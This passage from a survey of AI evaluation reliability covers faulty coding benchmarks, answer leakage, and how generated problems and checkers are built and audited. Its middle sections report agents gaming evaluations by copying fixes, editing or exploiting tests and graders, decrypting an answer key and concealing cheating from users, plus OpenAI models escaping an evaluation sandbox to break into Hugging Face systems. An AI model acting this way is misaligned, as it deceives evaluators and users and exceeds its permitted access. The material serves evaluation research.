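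As in SWE-bench Verified, some of these tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements. Others had misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one whose instructions call for a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Some tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

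These estimates have some weaknesses. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, some of which could be broken. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two reviews weren't completely independent of it. OpenAI hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra notes, so outsiders can't check them.

A model can pass some of the tasks classed as broken. If 249 of the 731 tasks were broken, 482 were sound. The best model's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 of the broken tasks, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient, and the model may have passed all of those. It must also have passed at least 36 tasks in which the engineers had found a different main fault, such as a missing requirement. Either the engineers judged some of these tasks too harshly,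 or the model had details that the task didn't give it.

#### Scale's repairs

Scale's most substantial response came in October 2026, when Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with the AI company Reflection AI. They reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded another 89, leaving 642 in the benchmark. The table sorts the repaired and discarded tasks by their main defect.

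| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading setup or software environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Dan and colleagues changed or removed 66% of the tasks. Many of the changes were technical, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the old grades were wrong. The first two rows are closer to what OpenAI meant by unfair tasks, and they add up to 156 tasks, or 21% of the original set.

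When a test required something unstated, Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions and left the test unchanged. One task involves scanning the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample" for a file called Sample.app, but the instructions didn't say to remove the ending. None of the systems they ran on the old version had solved this task. After they added the missing rule, all five systems they compared solved it. To check each repair, they had an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the official fix solve the repaired task from the new instructions alone.

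On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and failed only four, so most of the best models' earlier failures were probably due to faulty tasks. The high score doesn't rule out memorization, because the official fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions can't stop a model from recalling its training data. The repairs also left the benchmark nearly saturated. Dan and colleagues selected a harder set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but they say this set still doesn't separate the top four systems.

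### How leaks and faulty tests interact

Remembering the official fix helps a model most when the tests require details that the task doesn't state. For example, if the tests require a function named `get_annotation` and the task never mentions it, even a very good model will usually fail unless it remembers the name. Memory can add very little on a fair task that a strong model nearly always solves, as with the best models on GSM8K.

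For example, suppose that 23 of 100 tasks require unstated details. A model with no memory of the fixes solves 90% of the 77 fair tasks and 10% of the 23 unfair ones, for a score of about 72%. Now suppose it remembers the fixes for half the tasks in each group and always passes those. It gains about 10 points from the 23 unfair tasks but only about 4 from the 77 fair ones. Its score rises to about 86%, though it is no better at programming.

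Such an effect is possible in real scores. Aggarwal and Hu found that 30 leading submissions solved an average of 88% of the unflagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 31% of the flagged ones. Of the tasks that none of the 30 had solved, 85% were flagged. Further gains by the best models on such a benchmark would therefore have to come mostly from tasks with unfair tests, where memorization helps most.

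But an agent can also pass an unfair test without having seen the fix. It may guess the missing detail or infer it from the rest of the project's code, as a new developer would. A few tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had classed as fair involved an arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message, and nearly all the leading agents still chose what the tests expected. Aggarwal and Hu don't estimate how many passes come from memory. They suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. If a model can name a function like `get_annotation` from the issue alone, it probably remembers the name.

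Repairing the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did, removes most of this advantage because every model then gets the missing detail. It also removes a warning sign, since evaluators have reason to look for a leak when a model passes an almost impossible test. This is how OpenAI first noticed the problem with GPT-5.2.

### What developers report now

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some agents had copied fixes from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that after the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude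 Code with Opus 4.8. In July OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers but named no replacement for Pro.

Companies also report results on their own private benchmarks. Ganhotra cites an internal Anthropic coding test, OpenAI's Expert-SWE and CursorBench, from the coding-tool company Cursor. Outsiders can't check whether these benchmarks' tests are fair. Ganhotra argues that every published score, including those on internal benchmarks, should come with a record of how people audited the benchmark, which unstated requirements its tests enforce and what the developer did about leaks.

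DeepSWE, a public benchmark, has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and never submitted to the projects concerned, so the public code contains no official fix for a model to memorize. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's graders check what the software does, not how it is written. However, *TestJack* (2026) reports underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks, though this doesn't show that DeepSWE's own tests wrongly reject solutions.

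*Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, audits version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of computer tasks. He had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions, then reviewed the 15 tasks that received low ratings. Ten had real gaps, two were fine, and three were too specialized for him to judge. In one of the ten, even the official solution broke the task's instructions. These gaps remained after the benchmark's makers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task.

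In October 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that tries to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. It grades a patch's design as well as its correctness, and a patch that misses an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These scores leave more room for improvement than those on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but design is harder to check automatically than whether a patch passes a test.

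## Agents that find the answer or exploit the grader during a test

An agent can pass a well-made task without solving it. If it can browse the web, read files and run code, it may find the answer during the test, which is the acquired contamination described earlier. This can happen even if its developer removed every benchmark question from the training data, or if the benchmark is newer than the model. The agent may also get the grader to accept something that isn't a solution, which is grader gaming.

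In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for agents that had found the answer or exploited the grader in its past evaluations. A language model read the transcripts, which log what an agent did, and people checked each successful case. The table shows the rates that Hamin and Edelman report.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
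| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version (attacks on known software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. The averages also hide differences between models. According to CAISI, all five SWE-bench passes without a real fix came from OpenAI's o4-mini and made up 1% of its runs. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer, and none succeeded.

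A later audit of Cybench, cited in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), found a cheating rate of 3.4% (16 of 464 runs). That audit counted only successful runs, while CAISI's percentages include failed ones, so the two results are closer than they look.

Newer models still try to cheat on tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its own hacking evaluations, found attempts by every model it checked. GPT-5.4's rate of attempts was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI says it knows of no successful cheating in its published results, which its staff review by hand. More capable models didn't consistently try to cheat more often. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging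 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Answers on the web

In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI described what they called search-time contamination, in which an agent's web search finds the test itself. *Every Model Cheats* reports that their agents found published answers to about 3% of benchmark questions. When they blocked Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*. That drop presumably applies only to the affected questions, since losing the answers to 3% of a test could lower the overall score by about 3 points at most.

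Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face to exam-preparation sites and forums. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six medical tests. The agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test that many sites have copied, and to between 1% and 8% of those in each of the other five.

Web search raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, but leaked answers probably explain less than half of this gain. The agent was right about 97.5% of the time when it found the answer. If its accuracy on those questions would otherwise have been 72.5%, the leaks added about 6 of the 15 points.

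Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% for an agent tested on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related sites. But those 77 may have been harder. The agent also found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points to its score.

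On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key, according to the OECD incident record *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). The effect on the score was very small. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that an improved review flagged 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent run. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, of which five remained correct, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

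### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

Leaks had a much larger effect on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* explains that the benchmark's test environments included each project's full version history, which contained the official fix. An agent could therefore find the answer without going online.

Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its index because of this copying. The Decoder reports that before the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests. NIST notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalizing models that follow the intent of the instructions.

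*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such shortcuts were. The paper comes from Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers used language models to check 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks for shortcuts, and a second judge challenged each verdict. The table shows the results for the original SWE-Bench Pro. It counts a task as affected if any passing attempt involved a confirmed shortcut.

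| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

Most of the shortcuts involved the version history. The sharp falls in shortcut use among the newest models are hard to interpret, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach that history or the internet. Luo and colleagues therefore don't attribute the falls to better alignment. Shortcut use may also appear to fall because a model that stops copying fails the task, which removes that task from the comparison. This explains only a small part of the fall for Claude, since Fable 5 had used a shortcut on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

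The judges' accuracy is uncertain too. Two of the researchers labeled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31. The automatic verdicts matched all 31, but these were probably the easier cases.

Blocking one shortcut to an answer may leave another open. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the fix in the version history, and the old shortcut failed when they replayed it. But in one of seven new runs, the agent found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the environment. Luo and colleagues recommend testing every repair with new runs, which also show whether an agent can still solve the task without a shortcut.

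Evaluators who allow web access also have to decide which uses of it are legitimate. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives its reviewing model the rule "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." For Terminal-Bench, an agent may read a library's documentation, and it isn't penalized for searching for the solution if it fails to find it and then works out the answer itself. A run that retrieves the solution scores zero, even if the agent also did real work.

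### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed an ordinary benchmark honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that the tests contradict the written specification. They changed one expected result in the "one-off" version and added a check that contradicts an existing one in the "conflicting" version. They told agents to follow the specification and, if the tests were flawed, to stop and explain. Any pass therefore involved a shortcut, such as editing the tests or writing code that treats the tested cases specially.

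In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Its pass rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an explicit option to stop and ask for human help cut its pass rate from 54% to 9%, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original tasks.

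Every pass was a known shortcut, so the transcripts could also be used to test automatic reviewers. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Reviews like CAISI's could therefore miss many cases, although they use different models and instructions.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026. The runs covered only 20 tasks, and the set-up differed from the 2025 experiment, so the two rates don't show a trend.

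Some of the original tasks also had faults that Zhong and colleagues hadn't intended. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken, and some wouldn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the official fix failed each altered test, but every solution fails a broken test, so this check couldn't find the problem. An agent that edits such a file may be repairing an obvious defect.

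### Misconduct or an unclear rule

CAISI's definition of cheating does not depend on motive, so an evaluator can deny credit for a shortcut without knowing what the agent understood. To call the shortcut misconduct, the evaluator would need evidence about what the agent had reason to believe.

Luo and colleagues confirm a violation only if the transcript shows a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a connection to the grade. In one run that didn't qualify, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the grading rules required. A weak grader gave it full credit, but there was no sign that the agent had tried to exploit that weakness.

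Whether an act is cheating can depend on the setting. A programmer fixing a bug at work should check whether a newer version already contains the fix, but a job candidate solving the same problem in an interview should not. Faulty tests, like some in SWE-Bench Pro, make cheating even harder to identify, because an agent can pass them only by guessing an unstated detail or finding it somewhere.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids obviously impossible tasks. It describes situations that call for independent work, such as an interview or a competition, and plants clues leading to material the agent shouldn't use. An agent was counted as cheating if it followed a clue to the answer, but not if it only found the clue. Across ten categories, cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra never looked for an existing fix in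 the software tasks, but its overall rate was 47%, so good behavior on one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to others.

A model's cheating rate depends on how the task is worded and which agent software runs the model. In a chess task, agents used a chess engine much less when asked to show their ability "with other players" than when asked to beat the best chess algorithms. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate averaged 42% with Meta's own agent software and 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

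But unclear rules can't explain every case. When Zhong and colleagues asked agents only to implement the specification, not to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still took shortcuts more than 85% of the time on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. In a *CheatBench* task on protein design, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next step. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the 200 written dilemmas in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, though its shortcut rate on impossible tasks was 86%.

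It also matters whether the agent discloses what it did. In the same study, three models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of the runs in which they cheated. By contrast, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited a faulty test in *ImpossibleBench*, it broke an explicit instruction but said so in its summary. A user could have reversed the edit, although the automatic grader would have counted it as a success. The case for misconduct is strongest when the task states the rule and the agent breaks it and hides this, even though it could have reported that it was stuck.

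Asking an agent afterward isn't enough to establish whether it cheated. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

### Shortcuts on generated problems

If a program generates a problem just before the test, no website can already hold its answer. But the agent may still find the answer if the evaluator leaves an answer key, or the generator and its random seed, in the test environment. *CheatBench* includes two kinds of task that a program can easily generate, each with a planted answer key: factoring a number, and choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target. Six of the nine agents broke the rules in every run of these tasks, though this includes runs in which they used code after being told not to.

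For some problems, the evaluator doesn't need to store an answer. To check a factorization, for example, a grader can multiply the proposed factors. An agent then has no answer key to find, but it may still be able to exploit the grader. New questions don't fix a faulty grader, because the same loophole may work on every one. In CAISI's evaluations, several models exploited the same weaknesses in particular CVE-Bench tasks.

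Evaluators can look for loopholes before agents find them. Luo and colleagues describe an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an automated attacker could exploit 16% of the tasks using only their descriptions. On KernelBench, one of the benchmarks, repairs cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero while legitimate solutions still passed. Evaluators can also keep agents from interfering with grading. For example, Artificial Analysis reports that when Terminal-Bench 4.1 has to execute an agent's code during grading, it does so in a separate process with restricted permissions.

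## How generated problems are built and checked automatically

A generated test replaces a fixed list of questions with two programs. The generator, G, takes a random seed and a difficulty setting and produces a problem, x = G(seed, difficulty). The seed is a number that determines all the program's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same problem and a new seed usually produces a new one. The checker, V, takes the problem and a submitted answer, y, and returns 1 to accept the answer or 0 to reject it. All the answers that the checker accepts form its acceptance set:

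A(x) = { y : V(x, y) = 1 }

Let A(x) be the set of answers the checker accepts for problem x, and let C(x) be the set of answers that are correct for the problem as worded. A checker is sound if everything in A(x) is also in C(x), so that it never passes a wrong answer (a false acceptance). It is complete if A(x) contains all of C(x), so that it never fails a right answer (a false rejection).

### A worked example

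Suppose a generator draws the numbers 3, 5, 8, 9, 14 and 17, then picks three of them at random, 3, 5 and 14, and adds them to get 22. The problem is to choose numbers from the list that sum to 22, using each at most once. The generator doesn't have to solve the problem to guarantee that it is solvable, because it started from a solution, {3, 5, 14}. A solution used this way is called a planted solution.

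The generator has no record of the other three solutions, {5, 17}, {8, 14} and {5, 8, 9}. If the evaluator uses the planted solution as the answer key, the grading never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects three of the four correct ones. On a test of problems like this one, a perfect solver equally likely to find any of the four solutions would score 25%.

A better checker ignores the planted solution. It reads the answer as a list of numbers, confirms that each one is in the problem and is used only once, and checks that they add up to 22. It accepts all four correct answers and nothing else. Without the second step it would be unsound, because it would also accept 3 + 3 + 8 + 8.

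Even this checker depends on the wording of the problem. If the instructions left out "at most once", a model could reasonably answer 3 + 3 + 8 + 8, and the checker would reject it for breaking an unstated rule, as the too-strict tests in SWE-bench did. The checker also has to read answers correctly. If a model writes "5 + 17 = 22", a carelessly written program will count 22 as a third number used and reject a correct answer.

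Some test makers avoid multiple answers altogether. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) defines a family of tasks as a generator and a checker, much as above, but covers only problems with a unique answer, which the checker compares with a solver's output. In the example, changing the target to 19 would leave {5, 14} as the only solution. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), a visual reasoning test, searches for alternative solutions when a task should have only one, and keeps every admissible answer when a task can have several. Both approaches require searching through the possible answers, which soon takes much more computation as problems grow, while a checker that applies the rules only has to examine the answer it receives.

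### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

For a list of n numbers, checking an answer takes at most n − 1 additions. Trying every nonempty subset takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, or 63 for six numbers and more than a trillion for 40. An evaluator can therefore grade answers to problems that it couldn't solve itself.

The advantage is often smaller than in this comparison, because there are faster ways to solve the problem. A program can split 40 numbers into two halves, list the roughly one million sums each half can make, and look for a pair that adds up to the target. If the target is a small whole number T, a standard program can build a table of reachable sums for n numbers in about n × T steps, which is 40,000 for 40 numbers and a target of 1,000. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem of this type, but a careless generator may produce only easy ones.

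If the model can run code, a small problem of this kind mainly tests whether it can write a short, well-known program. *RLVE* (2025), which introduces 400 generated training environments, similarly argues that anyone who only wanted a sorted list would run a sorting program, so a model is asked to sort in order to exercise the reasoning involved. An evaluator has to decide whether to measure programming or reasoning, and state whether models may use tools.

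A slightly different question about the same numbers can remove the advantage entirely. No subset of the example list sums to 21, but if a model gives that answer, the checker has no subset to add up and has to do the search itself. It also has to search if the problem asks how many subsets sum to 22.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition for verification tools that faces this asymmetry. Each tool must decide whether a neural network obeys a stated property for every input in some range, and the organizers generally don't know the right answer beforehand. A tool that claims a violation must supply an input that causes one. The organizers run the network on that input and ignore the output the tool reports, because some tools had reported wrong outputs or none. When tools disagree,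 the organizers accept a claimed violation only if the input produces one. A tool that wrongly claims the property holds loses 150 points if another tool finds a violation, but it can earn 10 points if none does.

### What each kind of checker can miss

Rule checks like the one in the example are one of several options, and the choice depends on what a correct answer looks like.

| Checker | It accepts an answer that | What it can miss |
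|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | matches the result of the evaluator's own solver | Other correct answers, other notations, mistakes in the solver |
| Constraint check | satisfies every rule in the checker | Rules that the checker's author left out |
| Numerical interval | falls close enough to a computed value | Wrong methods that come close, and sound methods that fall just outside |
| Simulation | produces the required result in a simulated setting | Results reached in an unintended way, and differences from the real setting |
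| Reference program | behaves like a trusted program on the inputs tried | Inputs that nobody tried, and bugs in the trusted program |
| Test suite | passes a fixed set of tests | Untested faults, and correct solutions that the tests don't allow for |
| Proof checker | follows from the formal rules at every step | Formal statements that don't express the intended problem |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers used in training language models. It concludes that which kind of error a checker mostly makes depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its general type. Still, programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

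Notation causes many of the false rejections. A program that compares text treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Two evaluators could therefore score the same responses quite differently. *TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common reasons for rejecting correct answers.

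*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a much more extreme figure. A rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers in various subjects that a Gemini model had marked correct. But the Gemini model may have accepted some wrong answers, and the disagreement was greatest for lists and free text, which rule-based checkers handle badly. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such a checker would reject a correct numerical answer. Designers of generators can avoid much of this problem by asking for short answers in a fixed format.

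Intervals solve the notation problem for measurements but need a sensible width. In *PARAMETR-Bench*, a set of generated tasks in scientific data analysis, the designer writes a template such as "Did the model compute that galaxy {galaxy_ID} has redshift {z}?" and leaves blanks for the lowest and highest acceptable values. When the generator creates a galaxy with a redshift of 0.02978, it also fills in an acceptable range of 0.02928 to 0.03028. Because the generator produces both the data and the grading criteria, they stay consistent as it creates new problems. But any mistake in the generator carries over to the criteria, and a language model still has to compare the agent's report with them.

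A tolerance can also make a checker unsound. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. That would be reasonable for a measured length but not for a count. Even with a measured quantity, a partly wrong formula may happen to give an answer within the tolerance. Testing on several instances with different values makes this less likely, because the formula will probably fail on some of them.

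A constraint check can apply every written rule correctly and still accept an answer that defeats the purpose of the task. One benchmark in Gupta and Joshi's review asks models to find the rule behind some labeled examples, but its checker tests only whether the submitted rule produces the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with this checker listed the labels instead of finding a rule. Simulations have a similar weakness. In CAISI's hacking tests, some agents caused the effect that the grader checked for without exploiting the intended flaw.

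Reference programs are useful when nobody has a full specification. In ProgramBench, released by Meta in May 2026, an agent receives a program's documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version from the company Vetto, requires each test to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. The first condition rejects tests that contradict the original, and the second rejects tests that almost any program would pass. Vetto also removes duplicate tests, since a behavior tested five times would otherwise count five times toward the score. But an agent will lose points if it corrects a bug in the original program that the tests cover.

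Proof checkers come closest to perfect soundness. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, but the statement being proved may not be the intended one. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five proof benchmarks, 398 of them confirmed by formal proof. Translation mistakes made some statements trivially true, which inflated scores, while other statements were impossible to prove, which lowered scores. A person or another program still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem.

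### How often programming tests are wrong

Many coding benchmarks rely on test suites, which show only that a program produces the expected outputs on the inputs someone thought to include.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how random inputs can miss a bad solution. The task is to add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each point to the root separately. A randomly built tree with 100,000 points is typically only a few dozen levels deep, so the program needs at most a few million steps. To catch the program, a test suite has to deliberately include a tree that is a single chain of 100,000 points, on which the program needs about 5 billion steps and will probably exceed the time limit.

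To create such tests, He and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate inputs. Some produced random inputs within the stated limits, and others produced inputs meant to make plausible but flawed solutions fail. To get the expected outputs, they ran up to eight human-written solutions and looked for two that agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The resulting collection, HardTests, covers 26,600 competition problems. Of these, 25.4% needed a special function to compare outputs because comparing them as text wasn't enough, for instance when items could appear in any order.

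He et al. then compared HardTests with two older collections, TACO and CodeContests, on 1,253 problems. They used the competition sites' official verdicts or tests to decide which programs were really correct. The table gives results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model.

| Test collection | Passing programs that were correct, all levels | Correct programs that passed, all levels | Passing programs that were correct, hardest level | Correct programs that passed, hardest level |
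|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% | 100% |
| HardTests | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% | 95.0% |

On the hardest problems, over 80% of the programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong. This doesn't mean that TACO's tests accept 80% of wrong programs. If a share π of all submitted programs is correct, the tests pass a share r of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of passing programs that are correct is

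rπ / ( rπ + f(1 − π) )

If only 5% of the model's programs for the hardest problems were correct, the figures in the table would imply that TACO's tests passed about 22% of the wrong programs and HardTests about 4%. Even at 4%, nearly half the programs that passed would be wrong, because there are so many wrong programs. The problem shrinks as models improve. For GPT-4o, 82.4% of the programs that passed HardTests at the hardest level were correct.

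Among programs written by people, 79.1% of those that passed HardTests were correct, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, although HardTests passed many more of the correct programs. He et al. suggest that HardTests is especially good at catching slow programs, which were more common among the models' failures (30.0%) than among people's (14.9%).

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by language models often miss the kinds of bugs that people make, such as numbers too large for the computer's integer format. Longer test suites can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of one set of programs that an extended version rejected, but only about half of the disputed programs were wrong.

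### Testing the checker

Test makers can find many of these faults by running the checker on answers they already know to be right or wrong. If it misjudges any of them, it needs repair. In the subset example, they could submit all four solutions in several formats, along with wrong answers such as {5, 8}, {22} and {3, 3, 8, 8}.

*Veritas* (2026) audited the graders of several published benchmarks. A language model read each grading program's source code, looked for places where it might go wrong, and wrote candidate answers to test them. The audit counted a fault only after running a candidate through the real grader. For Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 graders accepted a wrong candidate or rejected a correct one. For DeepSWE, the coding benchmark built from newly written tasks, 36 of 106 graders gave full marks to the official fix after the auditors removed one block of changes, though some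 of those blocks may not have been essential.

Such an audit shows that a grader can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. Datacurve's comparison, based on real attempts at DeepSWE's tasks, put the benchmark's false acceptance rate at only 0.3%. Both results could be right if few agents submit the incomplete fixes that the graders miss. The more serious risk is that models trained against a grader will learn to exploit its gaps.

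Language models can write checkers too, but they tend to make them too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 combinations of models and settings. In every one, the generated checkers were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections it analyzed came from checkers that rejected every answer to their task. Running each of these checkers on one known solution would have exposed the problem.

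### Reasoning Gym

Reasoning Gym is a public library of more than 100 problem generators with matching checkers, in areas such as algebra, graph theory, logic and games (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025, *REASONING GYM*). It was built mainly for training, but evaluators can use it too. Some generator settings control difficulty, such as the number of points in a graph, and others control structure, such as the depth of a proof. Stylistic settings change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of variables.

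Stojanovski and colleagues require every task in Reasoning Gym to be checkable without human judgment, but automatic grading can still be wrong. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (*Reasoning Core*, 2026) audited 105 tasks and confirmed serious defects in the default version of 13. One checker gave full credit to any answer that wasn't blank.

As part of their method, Sileo and colleagues had a language model answer problems at the lowest difficulty settings and examined the cases that didn't receive full credit. When a capable model appears to fail a very easy problem, a fault in the problem or its grading is a likely cause. Other language models reviewed the source code, and people confirmed each fault by reproducing it. Sileo and colleagues don't use the results to rank the library against their own rival one, which they had already corrected in repeated rounds of review. The results do show that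 a widely available library can contain basic errors even though a program produces all its questions and grades.

### Solvable problems at a chosen difficulty

The simplest way to guarantee that a problem is solvable is to choose a solution first and build the problem around it, but the generator also has to state the problem correctly. Sileo and colleagues found a generator in SynLogic, another library, that could display constraints contradicting its stored solution. The stored solution is then wrong for the problem as shown, and the problem may have no solution.

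Other generators create a candidate problem, then discard it if it fails a check. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning with conflicting arguments, discards candidates that lack the pattern of reasoning a task is meant to test, and *VeRA* (2026) requires its generators to produce valid, nontrivial problems. Such filtering can shape the test in unintended ways. For example, if a generator keeps only the problems that its own solver can finish in a second, the hardest ones will never appear.

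In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) start from statements that programmers had to prove in order to verify real software, including parts of the Linux kernel. Existing tools had already proved these statements, so all of them are provable, but many were easy because the programmers had added hints to the code. Xu and colleagues removed the hints, which leaves the statements provable but makes the proofs harder to find. On one collection of examples, the success rate of the strongest automatic prover they used fell from about 99% to about 62%.

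A higher setting doesn't always make a problem harder. ArgGYM describes its 15 levels as increasing in structural richness and does not claim to have calibrated their difficulty. Two models tested on *PARAMETR-Bench* at three levels did worst on the hard problems but better on the medium ones than on the easy ones. That comparison used only two seeds, so chance could explain the result.

In the subset example, longer lists usually make a solution harder to find by exhaustive search, but they can also create many more solutions. If a list contains n random numbers up to M, and the target is about half their total, the expected number of solutions is roughly

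2ⁿ / ( M √(πn/6) )

A problem with 20 numbers up to 100 has about 3,200 correct answers, while one with 20 numbers up to a million has on average only about 0.3 besides the planted one. The second problem is much harder, even though the lists are equally long.

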